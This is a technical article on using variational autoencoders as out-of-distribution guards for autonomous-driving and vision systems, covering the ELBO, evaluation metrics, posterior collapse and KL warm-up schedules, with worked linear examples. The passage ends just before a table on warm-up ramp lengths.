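# Variational autoencoders as guards against out-of-distribution inputs: posterior collapse, KL warm-up, free bits and the limits of likelihood

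## What a variational autoencoder guard does

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that compresses data into short codes and rebuilds the data from them. Training on one dataset gives it a rough model of what that kind of data looks like. Engineers can therefore use a VAE as a guard, a model placed beside or before another system to flag inputs that the system shouldn't be trusted to handle. The guard is meant to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which don't come from the distribution that produced the training data. In-distribution data comes from the same source as the training data and includes examples held back for testing.

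A car's vision system trained on pictures of a sunny highway must return an answer even when the camera shows fog or a city street, and that answer may be badly wrong. A second model has to flag such inputs, but its builders cannot train it on examples of every scene that might turn up. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) describes a test of a VAE in almost exactly this situation. The VAE learned from 8,413 images of sunny highway driving, then scored 787 new highway images, the same images with fog drawn over them, and 488 city scenes. The city scenes were harder to distinguish from the highway images than the foggy ones were, presumably because fog alters nearly every pixel while a city street still has road, sky and cars in it.

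Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a vision system's own confidence cannot reliably identify out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier that separates cats from dogs needs only the features that distinguish them, and an aeroplane that shares some of those features can be confidently classified as a dog. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then measured how far dog pictures lay from the training classes in its internal features. These distances identified the dogs hardly better than chance. They also see fundamental limits in generative models such as VAEs, but these models do learn from the inputs themselves rather than from the labels.

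The idea of filtering inputs this way is older than the VAE. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of errors in networks in routine use, and tested a measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) restate the general idea, which is to fit a probability density to the training inputs and refuse to make a prediction where that density is low, because the predictor probably had too few examples there to learn from. Camera images require a density model that can handle many thousands of values at once, and the VAE is one candidate.

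### Encoder, latent code and decoder

The encoder takes an input x, such as a road image, and returns a mean μ and a variance s² for each dimension of a much shorter vector z, the latent code. These define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, q(z|x), over the codes that could plausibly represent the image. The VAE draws one code at random from that distribution. The decoder turns the code into a distribution over images, p(x|z), whose centre is used as the reconstruction.

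Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the objective, and there is no obvious way to compute this through a random draw. Kingma and Welling (2013) solved this problem in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the paper that introduced the VAE, by writing the draw as z = μ + s·ε, where ε is noise from a standard Gaussian. The randomness then comes only from ε, and z depends on μ and s through ordinary arithmetic, so the usual training methods apply.

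The model also needs a prior p(z), the distribution that it assumes for latent codes before any input arrives. The usual choice is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Prior and decoder together assign a probability density to any image whatever:

$$p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

This is the density the decoder gives the image, averaged over all the codes the prior allows. The integral cannot be computed exactly when the decoder is a neural network, so the training objective avoids computing it.

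### The training objective

For every input x,

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and training maximises its average over the training data. The expectation is the reconstruction term, which is the average log-probability the decoder assigns to the original input, given codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. If the decoder is a Gaussian of fixed variance, this term is the negative squared difference between input and reconstruction, up to scaling and a constant. The other term, the KL term, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the encoder's distribution for this input to the prior. It measures in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) how much that distribution differs from the prior, which is the same for every input.

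The bound holds for a simple reason, which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) sets out. For any code z, p(x) equals p(x, z) divided by p(z|x), the true distribution of codes given the input. Taking logarithms, averaging over the encoder's distribution, and both adding and subtracting log q(z|x) gives

$$\log p(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the two are equal only when the encoder's distribution matches the true posterior over codes. A low ELBO is therefore ambiguous for a guard. It can occur because the model assigns the input a low probability, or because the encoder approximates that posterior poorly, having been trained on nothing similar.

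When both distributions are Gaussian, as they usually are, the KL term needs no sampling. For one latent dimension it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.5\,(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$$

and the values for the separate dimensions add up. Suppose that the encoder returns μ = 1 and s² = 0.25 for some image. Then KL = 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats. Of this, 0.5 comes from the distance of the mean from zero, and 0.318 from the encoder's distribution being narrower than the prior. With μ = 0 and s² = 1 the result is exactly 0.

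The KL term is zero if the encoder returns μ = 0 and s² = 1 for every image, but the code then carries no information about the image for the decoder to use. The reconstruction term pushes the encoder towards distinct, narrow codes, and the KL term pushes it back towards the prior. Sometimes the KL term dominates in some or all dimensions, a failure known as posterior collapse.

### From a trained model to a guard

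Turning a VAE into a guard takes a handful of steps.

1. Train the VAE on in-distribution data only.
2. Choose an anomaly score, a single number that should be higher for less familiar inputs. It may measure how badly the VAE reconstructs the input, how unusual the latent code is, or how improbable the input is under the model.
3. Compute the score for in-distribution data held out of training. A network usually fits its training examples a little better than fresh ones, so scores on the training data would make the guard look quieter than it will be.
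4. Fix a threshold that only a small, chosen share of the held-out scores exceeds, say one in a hundred.
5. In operation, score each new input, flag it if the score passes the threshold, and hand it to a fallback.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built such a guard for emergency braking in a driving simulator. One network estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to brake. Heavy simulated rain could distort the estimate enough to cause a collision. They used a VAE to compare each incoming image with scores from a separate calibration set, and an alarm was meant to trigger a switch to another controller or to human supervision. They pooled evidence from several scores before raising an alarm because judging each score alone would have produced too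 many false alarms. The detection delay stayed under a second.

The guard relies on two assumptions. The first is that a model trained only on normal data reconstructs normal data well and other data badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, describes this assumption as widely adopted, but adds that an expressive autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct OOD inputs with low error. The second is that the model gives OOD inputs low likelihood. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) gives the reasoning for this. Maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the true data distribution to the model's, so a well-trained model should approximate the true distribution, in which OOD inputs are improbable. Both assumptions fail on some ordinary image datasets. Xiao and colleagues found that VAEs reconstructed unfamiliar images surprisingly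 well, and Nalisnick and colleagues found unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods than the training data.

Despite these problems, many authors still rely on autoencoder reconstruction to monitor autonomous systems while they run, according to the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

### Measuring a guard

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, report results that illustrate the usual measures. They trained their guard on images of normal driving in a simulator. They then added darkness, rain, snow and fog, let three different driving networks steer, and checked whether the guard raised an alarm a few seconds before the car crashed or left the road. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. The counts below are for a VAE guard with a threshold meant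 to give 5% false alarms in normal conditions.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Window shortly before a crash or road departure | 405 | 121 |
| Harmless window | 1,027 | 7,622 |

The guard raised an alarm on 405 of 526 dangerous windows, a true positive rate of 77%, and on 1,027 of 8,649 harmless windows, a false positive rate of 12%. Its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, was only 28%. Harmless windows outnumbered dangerous ones by about sixteen to one, so even a 12% false positive rate produced more false alarms than true ones. On a real road, where crashes are far rarer, the same two rates would give a much lower precision.

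All these figures depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. In OOD detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. If three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the ranking is reversed. Stocco and colleagues obtained 0.924 for the VAE, with dangerous windows in place of OOD inputs. This is a strong ranking, even though nearly three in four of the guard's alarms are false.

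Likelihoods call for a unit of their own, because the log-likelihood of an image depends heavily on how many values the image contains. Bits per dimension divides that out:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = \frac{-\ln p(x)}{d \,\ln 2}$$

Here d is the number of input values, and a lower result means a more probable input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. A model that treated all levels as equally likely would need 8 bits per dimension. The VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, needed 4.12 bits per dimension on test images from the same collection, or about 12,700 bits per image. Because a VAE yields only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, such figures tend to be too high.

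### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

In the driving experiment, the guard flagged 4.6% of windows in normal conditions, close to the 5% intended. With altered light and weather, it flagged 12% of the windows in which nothing went wrong. Stocco and colleagues attribute the increase to scenes that differed substantially from the training conditions but were not extreme enough to make the car misbehave. In such cases the guard correctly detects an unusual image, but the alarm is false as a warning about the car's safety.

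Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define this gap in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. The scope of a model is the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and any other input is out of model scope. Whether an input is OOD depends only on the training data, but whether it is in scope also depends on the model, so retraining a network changes its scope. In one of their examples, brightening photographs by a factor of two reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A guard that rejected all the brightened photographs as OOD would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

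The opposite mismatch, an error on an ordinary input, is more dangerous, and even a perfect OOD detector would not catch it. To see how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by using the true labels, and measured what share of the classifier's errors it caught. Even when the OOD images showed classes absent from training, which the classifier always gets wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most experiments. It did worse on distorted images and on images altered to deceive the classifier. The percentage depends on how many OOD images the test includes, because each extra image of a new class adds an error that the perfect detector always catches.

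*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) studies cases where an object detector misses people. Without any monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. When each of three standard OOD monitors, none of them a VAE, rejected the images it scored as suspicious, the detector found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the remaining images. A monitor trained on the detector's own failures raised the figure to 84.5%. This comparison puts the OOD monitors at some disadvantage, because the photographs came from the same source as the detector's training data and contained little novelty to find. On shifted images, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the advantage nearly vanished, with the figure averaging 34.2% for the failure-trained monitor and 32.8% for one that measures distance to the nearest training examples.

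Unfamiliarity still helps predict errors. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a newer alternative to the VAE, which fits a density to features from large pretrained vision models. The paper reports that the inputs this monitor flags carry a higher risk of error in a driving task, even though the monitor has no access to the driving model. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study runway detection during landing and assign separate monitors to the operating conditions that the designers specified, to OOD inputs within those conditions, and to signs that the model itself is failing. A VAE guard needs only normal data to fill the OOD role, whereas a failure monitor like the one Zimmermann and colleagues built needs labelled examples of the guarded system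 going wrong.

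## Posterior collapse: signs, causes and thresholds

In posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior whatever the input. Collapse is full if it affects every latent dimension and partial if it affects only some. In partial collapse, the other dimensions stay active, meaning that the encoder's output for them still varies with the input.

Collapse in a few latent dimensions is often harmless. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, distinguish five situations called posterior collapse, one of which is desirable. If a VAE has more latent dimensions than it needs to represent the data, the posteriors of the surplus dimensions match the prior and the remaining dimensions encode the data. Collapse becomes a problem when it affects dimensions that the decoder needs.

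The name "posterior collapse" can also suggest the opposite state, in which the encoder's distribution shrinks to a point as its variance goes to zero, so it helps to check which state an author means. Dai and colleagues point out that a VAE in this opposite state behaves like an ordinary autoencoder, and that a variance near zero marks a dimension that carries a lot of information. The KL term distinguishes the two states because it is 0 nats for a dimension whose posterior matches the prior and at least 4.1 nats for one with s² = 0.0001.

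### Measuring collapse

The simplest check is the KL term of each latent dimension, averaged over held-out data. An average can mislead, though, because a dimension may stay idle for most inputs and respond strongly to a few. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, therefore test inputs one by one. They call dimension i collapsed if

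$$P_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_i|x)\,\|\,p(z_i)) < \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

Lucas and colleagues use ε = 0.01 nats and δ = 0.01 for their main results, so a dimension counts as collapsed if its posterior is within 0.01 nats of the prior for at least 99% of inputs. They measure the extent of collapse by the percentage of dimensions that meet this test. Because this percentage depends on ε, they also plot it over a range of ε values.

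Another common measure is the number of active latent dimensions. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) count a dimension as active if the variance of its encoder mean across inputs exceeds 0.01.

Neither the average KL term nor its total proves that the code says anything about the input. Suppose that an encoder returns μ = 2 and s² = 1 for every image. The KL term is 2 nats, yet all images get the same code distribution. Mutual information, the amount that the code reveals about the input, corrects for this:

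$$I(x;z) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. In the example it equals q(z|x), so the two terms cancel and the mutual information is zero. The KL term can also be much larger than the mutual information in practice. He et al. trained a VAE on Yahoo text with beta, the weight on the KL term, set to 0.2. The KL term averaged 19.1 nats, but they estimated the mutual information at 3.3 nats.

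### A linear VAE by hand

A VAE with a linear encoder and decoder can be solved analytically. Lucas and colleagues proved that its best solution matches probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical method that splits data into uncorrelated directions and ranks them by variance. At that optimum, each active latent dimension represents one direction, so the directions can be analyzed separately.

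Take one direction, in which the data have mean 0 and variance L. The decoder multiplies the code by a weight w and treats what remains as noise with a fixed variance v. The encoder returns the mean ax and the variance s². Averaged over the data, and leaving out constants, the training objective for this direction is

$$J = -\frac{(1-wa)^2L + w^2s^2}{2v} - \frac{\beta}{2}\big(a^2L + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big)$$

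The numerator of the first fraction is the expected squared error. One part of it comes from imperfect reconstruction by the mean, and the other from the random draw of the code. For any given w, setting the derivatives with respect to a and s² to zero gives the best encoder:

$$a = \frac{w}{w^2+\beta v}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\beta v}{w^2+\beta v}$$

Putting these back into J, and writing u for w² + βv, leaves a function of one variable:

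$$J = -\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{L}{u} + \ln\frac{u}{\beta v}\right)$$

This has its maximum at u = L, but u cannot be smaller than βv because w² cannot be negative. If L is greater than βv, the best weight satisfies w² = L − βv, the encoder variance is βv/L, and the direction carries 0.5 ln(L/(βv)) nats on average. If L is βv or less, the best weight is zero and the dimension collapses. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) derives the same condition for each direction, and from it the ranges of settings that give no collapse, partial collapse or complete collapse.

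Now suppose that the data have three directions with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and that v = 0.5 and beta = 1.

| Data variance L | Decoder weight w | Encoder mean | Encoder variance s² | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.87 | 0.47x | 0.125 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71x | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The expected squared error falls from L to 0.5 in both active directions. In the direction with variance 4, this improves the reconstruction term by 3.5 nats and adds 1.04 nats to the KL term. In the direction with variance 1, the net gain is much smaller, because reconstruction improves by 0.5 nats and the KL term grows by 0.35. In the direction with variance 0.25, even perfect reconstruction would gain only 0.25 nats, and any code that captured part of that gain would increase the KL term by more than it improved reconstruction.

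The other measures are consistent with this. The variances of the encoder means are 0.875, 0.5 and 0, so two dimensions are active. If the data are Gaussian, the codes over the whole dataset follow the prior exactly, so the mutual information equals the total KL term of 1.39 nats.

As long as v is fixed, beta and v affect which directions survive only through their product. With v = 0.5, raising beta to 2 collapses the direction with variance 1, and raising it to 8 collapses everything. Lowering beta below 0.5 activates the direction with variance 0.25.

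### Does the threshold hold for real networks?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extended the condition for full collapse to nonlinear networks. Full collapse is stable when small changes to the collapsed VAE no longer improve the objective. As in the linear model, this happens once βv exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the largest variance in any direction of the data.

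They then trained nonlinear VAEs on both sides of the predicted value. For CIFAR-10 photographs, shrunk to 8 by 8 grey pixels and normalised, the largest eigenvalue was 23.78, and the KL term fell to zero at about that decoder variance. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, they fixed v at 1 and raised beta in a convolutional network. Collapse became complete near the predicted beta of 22.15. Below the threshold, latent dimensions seemed to collapse at different settings, much as the directions do in the example.

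The derivation assumes the data are Gaussian and covers only small departures from the collapsed state, so it doesn't rule out a better solution further away. A setting below the threshold also doesn't guarantee that training will produce an informative code.

*Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) analyzes both the course and the end point of training for linear VAEs, in the limit of very high-dimensional inputs. Above a threshold value of beta, the model collapses however long it trains. Just below the threshold, the error plateaus for a long time before falling, so a run that looks collapsed may only be slow. If beta is very small, surplus latent dimensions start fitting background noise. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) derives similar conditions for collapse in linear versions of conditional VAEs, which receive extra information alongside the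 input, and hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of latent variables. It also stresses that collapse depends on whether the encoder's variance is learnable.

### Choosing or learning the decoder variance

Many programs don't set v explicitly, but their loss function implies a value for it. A loss that adds the sum of squared errors to the KL term has v = 0.5. If the programmer averages the squared errors over the d input values instead, v becomes d/2, or 1,536 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Pixel values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25 each, so no direction in the data can have a variance above d/4. With beta at 1, the threshold therefore predicts full collapse for any set of such images. An engineer who finds a KL term of zero should first check whether the loss averages the squared errors.

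The obvious remedy is to learn v together with the network weights. In the linear example with a two-dimensional code, the best v is 0.25, the variance of the direction left out. Training would lower v from 0.5 to 0.25, and the active directions would then carry 1.39 and 0.69 nats, up from 1.04 and 0.35.

Lucas and colleagues compared fixed and learned variances in nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions, trained on handwritten digits. The table gives averages over five runs. A higher ELBO is better.

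| Decoder variance, fixed or at the start | Collapsed, fixed | ELBO, fixed | Collapsed, learned | ELBO, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | −1,450 | 74% | −1,022 |
| 1 | 27% | −1,022 | 48% | −1,011 |
| 0.1 | 3% | −3,697 | 29% | −1,025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | −38,613 | 23% | −1,031 |
| 0.001 | 0% | −504,259 | 27% | −1,039 |

A tiny fixed variance prevents collapse but makes the model a very poor description of the data, because the decoder then assigns almost no probability to ordinary reconstruction errors. Learning the variance avoids this problem, and all the learned values ended between 1.18 and 1.32. The models with the best ELBO in the table had nearly half their dimensions collapsed, so the number of active dimensions is a poor target in itself.

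On face images, the share of collapsed dimensions still ranged from 0% to 55% depending on the initial value of the learned variance, even though the variance always ended close to 0.1. The linear theory doesn't predict this. Lucas and colleagues take it as a sign that local optima contribute to collapse in deep VAEs.

Learning v doesn't always prevent collapse, even in the linear case, as *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* shows. If every direction has the same variance, a decoder that models all variation as noise already fits the covariance perfectly, so a code adds nothing. The remedy also assumes a single v for all inputs. Dai and colleagues warn that a separate network that outputs a different variance for each code can give one training example an infinite density and model everything else badly.

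### When training misses a better solution

In the cases above, collapse is the best solution for the given settings. He et al. studied cases where a better one exists. The previous section showed that the ELBO equals log p(x) minus the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior over codes. At the start of training, both distributions are close to the prior. When the decoder begins to use the code, the true posterior moves away from the prior, but the encoder's distribution may change too slowly to match it. The divergence then grows, and the easiest way to shrink it again is for the decoder to stop using the code.

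They observed this sequence on artificial text with a one-dimensional code. The means of the true posterior spread out while the encoder's means stayed near zero, and later both were at zero. They then made many encoder updates per decoder update until the mutual information stopped rising, and finished with ordinary training. On the Yahoo text, this raised the KL term from 0.0 to 5.6 nats and the number of active dimensions from 0 to 8 out of 32. The test negative log-likelihood improved slightly, from 329.0 to 328.2. Training took two to four times as long across their three datasets.

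Because the model and objective were the same in both runs, this is good evidence that the collapsed solution wasn't the best available. The evidence comes mainly from text, where collapse is especially common. On images of handwritten characters, the ordinary VAE had not fully collapsed, and the gain was smaller, from 3.0 active dimensions to 5.6.

Dai and colleagues attribute posterior collapse to poor local optima that have little to do with the KL term. They proved that even a tiny nonlinearity in the decoder can create such an optimum. For certain datasets, the objective has a global optimum that reconstructs every example perfectly and a local optimum where the encoder returns the prior and the decoder returns the average example.

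Dai and colleagues experimented with plain autoencoders, which have no KL term. As they added layers, the reconstruction error on the training data first fell and then rose. A deeper network could in principle copy a shallower one, so the rise was a failure of optimisation. A VAE with the same architecture has the same problem. For given weights, the best decoder variance v is the average squared reconstruction error, so poor reconstruction makes v large, which puts more directions below the collapse threshold. On face images, deeper VAEs did have more encoder variances near 1. Dai and colleagues add that KL warm-up, which raises beta gradually during training, can do little about a network that reconstructs badly even without a KL term.

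*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) examines how the reconstruction and KL terms pull on the encoder's variance. If the reconstruction term's pull fades faster than the KL term's as the encoder's standard deviation s approaches 1, the dimension ends up at the prior. A larger s also adds noise to the code, which makes it less useful and further weakens the decoder's response to it. The information in a dimension is roughly 0.5 ln(1 + S/s²), where S is the variance of the encoder's means. In the linear example, this formula gives exactly 1.04 and 0.35 nats.

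Demisse's remedy is to draw codes with the noise s^λ·ε, where λ is at least 1, while still computing the KL term from s². On handwritten digits, an ordinary VAE kept 14 of 30 dimensions active and the modified one kept 29. But the modified objective is no longer a true lower bound on the log-likelihood. With μ = 0, s = 0.5 and λ = 2, the KL term for the distribution that produces the codes should be 0.92 nats, but the modified objective uses 0.32. This makes the modified VAE's reported likelihoods look too good compared with those of an ordinary VAE, although the count of active dimensions doesn't depend on the understated KL term.

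### When the decoder doesn't need the code

An autoregressive decoder predicts each pixel or word from the ones before it, and a strong one can model the data without the code. Using the code then increases the KL term but improves reconstruction little. Demisse trained ordinary VAEs with 512 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10. With a decoder that treated pixels as independent given the code, 173 latent dimensions were inactive and the model reached 4.65 bits per dimension. With an autoregressive decoder, 378 were inactive and the model reached 3.52, which is better. The likelihood improved even though most of the code went unused, so a good likelihood is no evidence against collapse.

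Wang and colleagues proved that the true posterior equals the prior exactly when the latent variable z is non-identifiable, meaning that the likelihood of the data, p(x|z), is the same for every value of z. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(z) times p(x|z), so it equals the prior if and only if p(x|z) doesn't change with z.

Their example is a model with two latent clusters and a very flexible decoder, fitted to data that also form two clusters. One maximum-likelihood solution matches each latent cluster to a real one. Another makes both latent clusters reproduce the whole dataset, so cluster membership carries no information about the data. Because the two solutions have the same likelihood, maximum likelihood does not favor the informative one. They also found collapse without an encoder when they sampled from the true posterior of a linear model while increasing its noise.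 *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) reaches a similar view from classical factor analysis and argues that "latent variable collapse" would be a better name.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues built decoders in which different codes always give different output distributions. On the Yahoo text, 80% of their model's dimensions were active, compared with none in an ordinary VAE, and the log-likelihoods were nearly the same (−519.5 against −519.7). Their model takes much more computation to train. It also guarantees only that the output distributions differ, so they can still be almost identical.

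### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these accounts are compatible. The threshold determines whether using a code improves the objective at given values of beta and v. A lagging encoder or a poor local optimum can prevent training from finding a useful code even when one would improve the objective. In either case, non-identifiability describes the resulting decoder, and Demisse's account describes how the encoder's variance reaches its collapsed value. A strong decoder reduces the benefit of using a code, but collapse also occurs in the example, where the decoder is linear and therefore very weak.

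Researchers disagree about what causes collapse. Wang and colleagues conclude that it arises mainly from the model and the data rather than from inference or optimisation. The text experiments of He and colleagues are evidence against this as a general claim, because changing only the training procedure restored the latent code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the true posterior, and that an encoder can collapse when the true posterior has not. Lucas and colleagues proved, for linear VAEs only, that the ELBO adds no local optima beyond those of the likelihood.

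The threshold is the easiest thing to check in a collapsed model. If βv exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, the settings are enough to explain full collapse. If βv is well below that eigenvalue, it is worth retraining from another starting point or with extra encoder updates. If the retrained model has more active dimensions and a higher ELBO, the collapsed run had missed a better solution. If the ELBO stays the same, using the code does not improve the likelihood, and the builder has to change the model or the objective.

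### What collapse does to a guard

After full collapse, every input gets the same code distribution and therefore the same reconstruction distribution. The KL term is zero for all inputs, so it is no better than chance as an anomaly score. With a Gaussian decoder, the reconstruction is the average of the training data, and the reconstruction error measures how far an input lies from that average.

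Two inputs to the linear example show that collapse can reverse the guard's ranking. The normal input lies at 4 in the direction with variance 4, two standard deviations from the mean, and at 0 elsewhere. The faulty input lies at 1.5 in the direction with variance 0.25, three standard deviations from the mean. After full collapse, their squared errors are 16 and 2.25, so the guard ranks the normal input as more anomalous. With the two active dimensions from the table, reconstruction from the encoder's mean leaves squared errors of 0.25 and 2.25, and the guard ranks them correctly.

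A VAE with an autoregressive decoder is an exception, because even when fully collapsed it is still a working density model, and its likelihood can rank inputs without using the latent code.

After partial collapse, scores that use only the code miss deviations in the directions the encoder ignores. In the example, the encoder ignores the direction with variance 0.25, so the faulty input gets a KL term of 0.70 nats, the lowest value possible, while normal inputs average 1.39. The reconstruction error does reveal the fault, because the decoder always returns 0 in that direction and the whole deviation remains in the error.

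## KL warm-up: raising the weight of the KL term during training

KL warm-up, or KL annealing, starts VAE training with beta, the weight of the KL term, at or near zero and then raises it to its final value, usually 1. It is meant to prevent collapse early in training, before the decoder has learned to use the code.

At the start of training, the decoder's weights are small or random, so giving different inputs different codes hardly improves the reconstruction, while the resulting KL term still counts in full toward the loss. The easiest way to lower the loss is to match the encoder's output distribution to the prior. The code is then mostly noise, and the decoder reconstructs best by ignoring it. Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues (2016) observed in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* that latent units that collapsed early in this way stayed inactive for the rest of training.

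In the linear example, suppose the decoder weight for the direction with variance 4 has only reached 0.1, on the way to 1.87. With beta at 1, the best encoder for that weight has mean 0.20x and variance 0.98, which is almost the prior. With beta at 0.1, it has mean 1.67x and variance 0.83. The code then follows the input much more closely, and the gradient that increases the decoder weight is about eight times as large.

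### Linear, sigmoid and cyclical schedules

The simplest schedule is linear. If t counts training steps and T is the length of the warm-up,

$$\beta(t) = \min(1,\; t/T)$$

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, used a smoother curve. They modelled sentences with an autoregressive decoder, and with the ordinary objective nearly every run ended with a KL term of zero. They therefore started with a weight of zero and raised it to 1 along a sigmoid, which has the general form

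$$\beta(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here t₀ is the step at which beta reaches 0.5, and k sets the steepness. With t₀ = 25,000 and k = 0.0002, for example, beta rises from 0.007 to 0.993 over 50,000 steps. It stays below 0.1 for the first 14,000 steps, whereas a linear schedule of the same length passes 0.1 after 5,000. Bowman and colleagues tuned the rate of increase and plotted the first 50,000 steps of a typical run. The KL term spiked while beta was too small to penalize it much, dropped as beta rose, and then slowly climbed again.

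Sønderby and colleagues, who credit the idea to earlier work, used the linear schedule for hierarchical VAEs. When training on handwritten digits, they raised beta from 0 to 1 over the first 200 of 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The cyclical schedule repeats the ramp several times. Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, divide training into M equal cycles. If τ is the fraction of the current cycle that has passed, the linear version is

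$$\beta = \min(1,\; \tau/R)$$

so beta rises during the first part R of each cycle, stays at 1 for the remainder, and drops back to 0 when the next cycle begins. Their defaults are M = 4 and R = 0.5. In a run of 40 epochs, each cycle has five epochs of rising beta and five at 1.

Cyclical schedules repeat the ramp because an autoregressive decoder that starts with a poor code learns to rely only on the preceding words. A single ramp gives the decoder a better code, but while the KL weight beta is near zero, the encoder's distributions tend to shrink to points. From the second cycle on, the decoder starts with codes already trained with beta at 1, so it learns from proper distributions.

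### The final optimum stays where it was

The decoder variance v is still 0.5, and we assume that beta rises slowly enough for the linear model to stay at its optimum throughout. The table gives the average KL term in each direction, in nats.

| Beta | Variance 4 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0 |

At beta = 0.1 all three directions are active. The smallest one disappears when beta reaches 0.5, because βv then equals its variance. A model trained with beta at 1 from the start would also lose it. Warm-up changes the path of training but not the optimum, which depends on the final values of beta and v, so making T ten times as long would only postpone the loss.

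Raising the KL weight slowly may help training reach a better solution when a lagging encoder or a poor local optimum would otherwise prevent it. Warm-up cannot help when the collapsed solution is the best one for the final settings.

### Does warm-up prevent collapse?

Lucas and colleagues tested this on nonlinear VAEs trained on handwritten digits. They raised beta from 0 to 1 over the first 100 of 1,000 epochs, with the decoder variance fixed at one of several values. After 80 epochs, fewer latent dimensions had collapsed than at the end of training, by which time the models had returned to the collapsed solution.

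The result was different when training also learned the decoder variance v. On face images, warm-up led to a smaller variance than ordinary training, and fewer dimensions collapsed. This was expected from the linear theory, because a model that reconstructs well while beta is small can lower v, and a lower v puts more directions above the collapse threshold.

The linear example can reproduce the effect with a three-dimensional code and a learned v. If beta is 1 throughout, v can fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and stop there, because noise of that size already accounts for the smallest direction. While beta is below 1, the objective keeps improving as v shrinks. If v has reached 0.1 by the time beta reaches 1, all three directions stay active, with 1.84, 1.15 and 0.46 nats. The likelihood is the same in both cases, so warm-up has only selected one of several equally good solutions. When the data have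 more directions than the code, as images do, the leftover error determines the best v in a linear model, so v is no longer free to vary. The lasting effect on face images therefore suggests that deep VAEs have local optima that warm-up can help them avoid.

For text, the length of the ramp can determine whether the model collapses. When He and colleagues followed a common recipe and raised beta from 0.1 to 1 over ten epochs, the model still collapsed completely on both of their text collections, Yahoo and Yelp. They then tried linear ramps from 0 to 1 of four lengths. In the table, the KL term, the mutual information (MI) and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) are in nats, and a lower NLL is better.

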